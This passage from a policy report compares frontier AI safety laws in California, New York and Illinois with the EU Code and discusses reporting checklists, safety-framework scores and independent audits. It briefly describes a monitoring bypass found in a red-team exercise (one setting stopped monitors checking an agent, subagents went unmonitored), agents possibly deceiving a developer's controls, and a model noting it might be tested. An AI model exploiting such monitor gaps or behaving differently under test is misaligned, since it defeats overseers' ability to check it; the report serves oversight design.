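Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. The European maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, but the state would find it hard to identify a false statement without access to the evidence. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues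 that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's protection for employees who report dangers is therefore important to its enforcement.

### New York and Illinois

New York originally passed a stricter law which, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". In 2026 the state replaced it with a new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which is much closer to California's law. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

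New York's rules differ from California's in a few other small ways. In its framework, a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Companies must send summaries on internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The office can also write detailed rules, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes, so it could require more disclosure without a new law.

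Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it follows the same template as the other two. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement starts in January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader move from companies' own reports to independent verification.

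Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

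Illinois officials also receive only the redacted report, so a private auditor paid by the developer would see more than the regulator. The officials would have to judge from that report whether the auditor had been too lenient. The reverse is true in Europe, where the AI Office reads the full Model Report.

The audit also covers only whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. If that framework defines a dangerous capability too narrowly, the company could follow it and still pass.

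| Rule | Who picks scenarios | Must the developer state a time horizon? | Must it disclose test conditions? | Who sees the unredacted version | Who may challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must cover four listed risks | Forecasts for capability tiers, but no harm horizon | Yes, to the AI Office | The AI Office, subject to national security laws | The Commission; businesses that build on the model may complain |
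| California, SB 53 | The developer, within the law's definition of catastrophic risk | No | Only summaries of assessments and results | No outsider routinely | The Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, within the same definition | No | Only summaries of assessments and results | No outsider routinely | The Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, within the same definition | No | Only summaries, in machine-readable form | The auditor | The Attorney General; the auditor can report deviations |

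The state laws may not last in their current form. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and describes the New York and California laws as likely targets. The Illinois bill would let a company follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

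### Fifty deaths in a single incident

All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
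- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition sums risk only over scenarios in which a single incident causes harm above the threshold. It excludes smaller incidents, even when many of them together do far more damage. The five cases in the table are invented.

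| Case | Total harm | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised AI agent carries out one cyberattack | $1.2 billion in property damage | Yes |
| Unsupervised agents carry out 1,000 unrelated cyberattacks | $5 billion, at $5 million each | No |
| A group uses a model's expert help to release a nerve agent | 60 deaths | Yes |
| A group uses a model's expert help to set off an ordinary bomb | 60 deaths | No |
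| A model gives users bad medical advice over three years | 500 deaths, each in a separate case | No |

The second case fails only because no single attack is large enough. If the agents had used the same software flaw every time, lawyers could argue over whether the attacks were one incident, since the laws don't explain when related attacks count as one. The same difficulty arises with gradual harm, because there might be no incident to measure if AI systems slowly shifted public opinion through millions of conversations.

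The bomb also falls outside the definition, because ordinary explosives are not on the list of weapons and people carried out the attack. A developer could therefore leave out GAO's explosives scenario and still satisfy the definition, however many people such an attack might kill. The European Code covers more kinds of harm, because it has no numerical threshold and lists manipulation as one of its four risks. But it also leaves developers and officials more room to disagree about what counts as a systemic risk.

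The definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that people could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general AI model. A company therefore could not use the excuse that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. Anthropic objected that GAO's test had not shown an advantage over an internet search, and that objection would matter under this definition if the weapon were on the list.

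None of the three laws sets a harm horizon. One advantage is that deaths several years after a model's release can still count, but a developer that looked only one year ahead does not have to disclose that.

A fixed threshold gives companies a clear standard and keeps officials from receiving too many reports of minor harm. Other laws already cover much of the harm below the threshold, such as fraud and medical negligence. Still, the number is a political choice. New York's earlier text required 100 deaths or serious injuries, so an incident that killed 80 people and caused little other damage would have been below the old threshold but is above the new one. California requires an annual review of which models and companies its law should cover, but not of how it defines catastrophic risk.

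Legislators could cover repeated harm by adding a cumulative threshold, such as more than 50 deaths in 12 months from incidents with a common cause. They would have to specify the period, and investigators would need a rule for deciding which incidents share a cause. Such a threshold would be harder to enforce, but it would cover the second case if the attacks exploited the same weakness.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the related reporting duty can be. The attack caused no known deaths or damage near $1 billion. In California it would probably count as a "critical safety incident" only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Whether it met those conditions is open to argument. The European Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches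 as reportable, with a five-day deadline and no minimum number of deaths.

### How much developers should decide

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi et al., 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), makes the best case for leaving these choices to developers. It argues that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, and lets public bodies verify their claims. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. On this view, SB 53's main purpose is to produce the evidence for better laws later.

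The speed of change supports this argument. If task horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than twentyfold between the signing of SB 315 and the first possible audit in 2028. If the law had named particular tests in July 2026, they would probably be far too easy by then, and every developer would still have to run them. Companies also know things about their internal use of models that no legislator could have anticipated.

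But the case for trusting developers depends on verification, and SB 53 provides little. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the law does not authorise it to test a model or read the unredacted framework. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

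Experts also often have conflicts of interest. One of the study's authors has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for the California office that receives the reports. These moves, which the study discloses, illustrate how few people have the necessary knowledge and how often they end up working for the companies that others must check. They do not show that the study's conclusions are wrong.

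The strongest objection to developers' discretion is that a company gains from defining its own duties narrowly or vaguely if the law punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for their content. Suppose one company promises to monitor the written reasoning of every agent in every test, and another promises "appropriate monitoring". If both skip monitoring in one set of tests, the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a penalty of $1 million, while the second can argue that it complied.

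Rules that specify which risks developers must assess but leave the methods open would reduce this problem. The European Code already does this with its four risks. A developer can still write a weak scenario for a cyberattack, but it can't avoid the subject, and the AI Office can compare its scenario with those of other companies. New York could move in the same direction because its office has the power to make rules. The office could decide that describing a threshold "in detail" means naming the tests, the test conditions, and the scenarios the company considered but left out.

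## Reporting standards and independent audits

New York's new office could base much of its definition of "in detail" on STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. A good checklist lets readers judge a test from the developer's write-up, but they still have to trust that the write-up is accurate and complete. Someone from outside the company needs access to its records, staff and models to check that.

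### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria apply to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

| Group | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The ability and threat model that the test informs; the scores that would count for or against a dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
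| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it; who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement |
| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards that were on; the prompts, tools, sampling methods and computing limits |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
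| Baseline (5) | Who the human participants were, how they scored, and what time and resources they had; or why there were none, and what to compare the score with instead |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; expected performance in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

Only about 23 of the criteria can apply to a typical test, because some are for human graders and others for automated ones, and the baseline criteria come in two versions. Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. For elicitation, a developer gets half a point for listing its prompting methods and tools, and a full point for also giving details such as its computing limits. McCaslin and colleagues think a report that falls short on any criterion gives outsiders too little information to scrutinise the tests.

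STREAM covers several choices that can decide an assessment's conclusion. A developer has to give results under other test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that it didn't try any. It must also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it committed to that standard before the test. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that it will raise the risk level if the results meet at least three of five conditions. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by 30 percentage points. A developer that sets its threshold only after seeing the score can too easily justify a slightly higher one.

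The developer also has to predict how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or over 12 to 24 months if the developer plans to release the weights. This is close to a validity period. But none of the 28 criteria requires the developer to state a harm horizon, the period over which it counts harm, so a report could get full marks without one. A report on a badly designed test could also get full marks, since STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting.

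### Scores for three model reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum requirement, and for eight, at least one met the full requirement. The reports scored much lower on individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

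No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what results would have changed a conclusion.

The format of a virology test hid an improvement between two OpenAI models. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to select all the correct answers and no others. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time in the easier format but only about 3% of the time in the harder one. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide differences between strong models.

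The Opus 4 report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. The report gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan. On a test that short, a score of 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the model took an easier format of the virology test than the experts did, so the comparison on that test overstates the model's relative performance.

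Developers often use the comparison with human performance to rule out danger. Reed and colleagues draw on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and treat a score below expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out a risk. STREAM's advice on leaving sensitive details out of public reports also draws on the Forum's guidance on hazardous information. The industry's own norms therefore already support part of what STREAM requires. But this threshold can only rule out a risk for models that score below it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached expert level on all six tests in mid-2025, those tests could no longer show that it or later models were safe. Developers would need harder tests, or trials that measure how much a model helps real people.

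The study is small and old for this field, and all three researchers also helped write STREAM. But they sent the companies their assessments and considered objections before settling the scores. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

### Scores for safety frameworks

A model report describes tests that a developer has already run, whereas a safety framework describes what the developer promises to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation, a reason and a suggestion for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

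| Area | Median company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The combined score of 39% in risk analysis is what an imaginary company would get by copying the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. If three companies each met a different third of the criteria, each would score 33% but the combined score would be 100%. The low combined score in risk analysis means that for many of the criteria, no company had made a strong commitment, so copying competitors would not be enough to score well. In governance, companies could improve much more by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has established models in other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be developed.

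The criteria follow the framework of Campos and colleagues, in which a developer may leave out a known risk only if it documents a good reason. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody had identified before. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without the measurable conditions an outsider would need to check whether they had stayed within their limits.

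Campos is also a co-author of the study, so its benchmark partly reflects the researchers' own view of good practice. The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score applies to an old version. The study still found that some companies had weakened commitments without explaining why, which anyone can verify from the documents.

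### Levels of assurance

An audit is supposed to check whether such documents are true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of a developer's whole organisation, covering misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also propose four assurance levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit can justify.

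Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor gets more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation. At level 3, the auditor takes even less for granted, and at level 4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and a move to level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 currently impossible for technical and organisational reasons.

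The access an auditor needs grows with the level and scope of the audit. It can include the internal workings of models, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. On this scale, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would rank near the bottom, because METR assumed that OpenAI's answers to its checklist were true.

Ruling out deception is much harder than finding mistakes. Suppose a company has falsified 1% of its test records. An auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one false record, and may be able to recognise it by repeating the test. But if the company has left its worst results out of the archive, no sample from the archive will reveal them. The auditor would have to compare the archive with data the company can't easily edit, such as independent measurements of when its computers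 were running.

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally binding. An external auditor could read the company's own summaries or inspect its systems for months, so the promise means little until the companies specify what access the auditor will have and what standard the audit will follow.

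### Auditors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, usually in the developer's own offices. American nuclear plants already have at least two resident government inspectors each, and bank supervisors are permanently stationed at the largest banks.

METR's three-week exercise against Anthropic's monitoring software in March 2026 showed why such access is useful. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors stopped checking it. Monitoring also missed the work of subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task. Testing the model from outside would not have revealed the first flaw, and METR thought it would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

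Some evidence also disappears before a model is finished. During part of o3's training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. If such remarks later stop, an evaluator who sees only the final version can't tell whether the awareness is gone or just no longer stated. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine versions saved during training, as well as how agents are monitored and what they can access.

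Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, which is much weaker than a commitment.

When Charnock and colleagues published their proposal in September, only two short assessments had taken place, the exercise at Anthropic and the investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. They could not query the main model involved, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. A company's monitoring can also change soon after a short visit ends. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three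 months and a way to raise serious unresolved concerns with the board.

Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may become too friendly with its staff. They could rotate, or colleagues who have never worked there could review their findings. Rotation would require each new evaluator to learn the company's systems from scratch.

### Checking a claim that risk is "very low"

Suppose a developer reports on 30 April that the risk of its model enabling a catastrophic cyberattack is "very low". All names and figures in this example are invented. The auditor first asks for a number, and the developer explains that it means a chance below 1% over the next 12 months. It estimates the risk as

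R = N × g × c × d

Here N is the number of serious attempts per year. The other terms are the chances of getting past the safeguards (g), getting good enough help (c) and not being stopped (d), from the comparison of AISI's and GAO's tests. With 20 attempts, g at 10%, and c and d at 5% each, the risk is 0.5%.

The developer considered only criminals who use its public website. The auditor asks for a record of the scenarios the developer dropped, and has a separate team write its own list. That team adds criminals who steal an employee's login and so avoid the public filters, with an estimated risk of 0.3%. A single real event in the incident logs that fits none of the scenarios would also show that a list is incomplete. No record can prove that a list is complete, so the auditor has to judge whether the remaining gaps are likely to matter.

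The auditor determines the coverage date from release records, which show that the developer's evidence ends on 1 March and that a version with better tools came out on 10 April. The auditor tests the new version and finds that c has risen from 5% to 8%. Deciding in general how large a change requires a new assessment takes judgement, but in this case the auditor can run the test.

The developer assumed that c would stay constant over the one-year validity period. The auditor can check how much earlier models improved after release and repeat the test every three months. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether current methods for keeping models aligned will still work in three, six and twelve months. If the auditor records the answers with their dates, anyone can later check how accurate they were. Still, nobody can measure next year's progress in advance. If c doubles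 every six months, its average over the year is 2.2 times its starting value, and the risk rises to 1.1%. Over six months the risk would be about 0.36%, which is within half of the yearly limit, so the developer could defend a six-month claim more easily than a one-year claim. Brundage and colleagues would also have audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, even if the validity period has not ended.

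According to the test logs, the model had one attempt at each task. When the auditor allows five, c rises to 15%. If the attempts were independent, c would have risen to 23%, so the model evidently fails some tasks for the same reason every time. The new test measures what the model can do under those conditions, but the auditor still has to judge whether real criminals would be as persistent and whether their targets would resemble the test network.

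Sensitivity analysis brings these checks together by changing the assumptions and recalculating the result.

| What the auditor changes | Chance of an attack within a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% |
| Adds the stolen-login scenario | 0.8% |
| Uses the April version | 0.8% |
| Assumes that c doubles every six months | 1.1% |
| Allows five attempts | 1.5% |
| Makes all four changes | about 5% |

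Adding the scenario or using the April version leaves the risk below 1%, but doing both raises it to 1.1%. An auditor who changed only one assumption at a time would miss this. The table also shows that more work would be most useful on the number of attempts, which makes the biggest difference and is easy to test.

The auditor can't measure N or d in advance, but can work out how wrong they would have to be to raise the developer's original estimate to 1%. The estimate stays below 1% only if there are fewer than 40 serious attempts a year or defenders miss fewer than 10% of attacks. Police and security companies may be able to judge whether those limits are realistic, even if they couldn't have supplied the original figures.

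In this case the auditor should not confirm the claim. The evidence supports it for the March version and for attackers who try only once, but realistic changes to those conditions put the risk above the developer's own limit. The public and its representatives should decide whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable, because an auditor has no special authority to do so.

Many developers don't publish a calculation. When they don't, an auditor can go through the argument and ask which statements would change the rating if they were false. The results are less precise, but they still show which assumptions the rating depends on and which hardly affect it.

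### Redaction, payment and scarce expertise

A developer can have good reasons to remove passages from an audit report, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding details that would help an attacker, but avoiding embarrassment is not one of them. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the missing passages affect the conclusions. Readers would then at least know when they are relying on the evaluator's word.

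Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but they work much like the veto Anthropic had over one of METR's reviews. They would do less damage if the evaluator publicly registered each assessment when it began, because people would notice a missing report and could ask about it.

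Some developers will hesitate to agree to audits for legal reasons. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company may fear that a frank audit will be used as evidence against it. As long as audits are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take this risk. Legally requiring audits of all frontier developers would remove that disadvantage.

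Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois law forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still switch auditors the next year or sound out several before hiring one. If each of three auditors independently had a 30% chance of passing a company that should fail, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would pass it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors.

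Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them have worked for the developers or may want to. Cooling-off periods help, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. But strict rules would shrink an already small pool, so Charnock and colleagues prefer disclosing and managing conflicts to excluding everyone with past ties. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for more auditing, has a conflict of interest too, because several of its co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR, and would probably get more work if governments and companies followed its advice.

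When information is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The statement should specify what the third party checked, for example "we repeated 50 of the 200 tasks with our own prompts and got similar scores" rather than "we reviewed the evaluation", so that readers can judge how much weight to give the check. A developer can also black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question and still show how difficult the question is.
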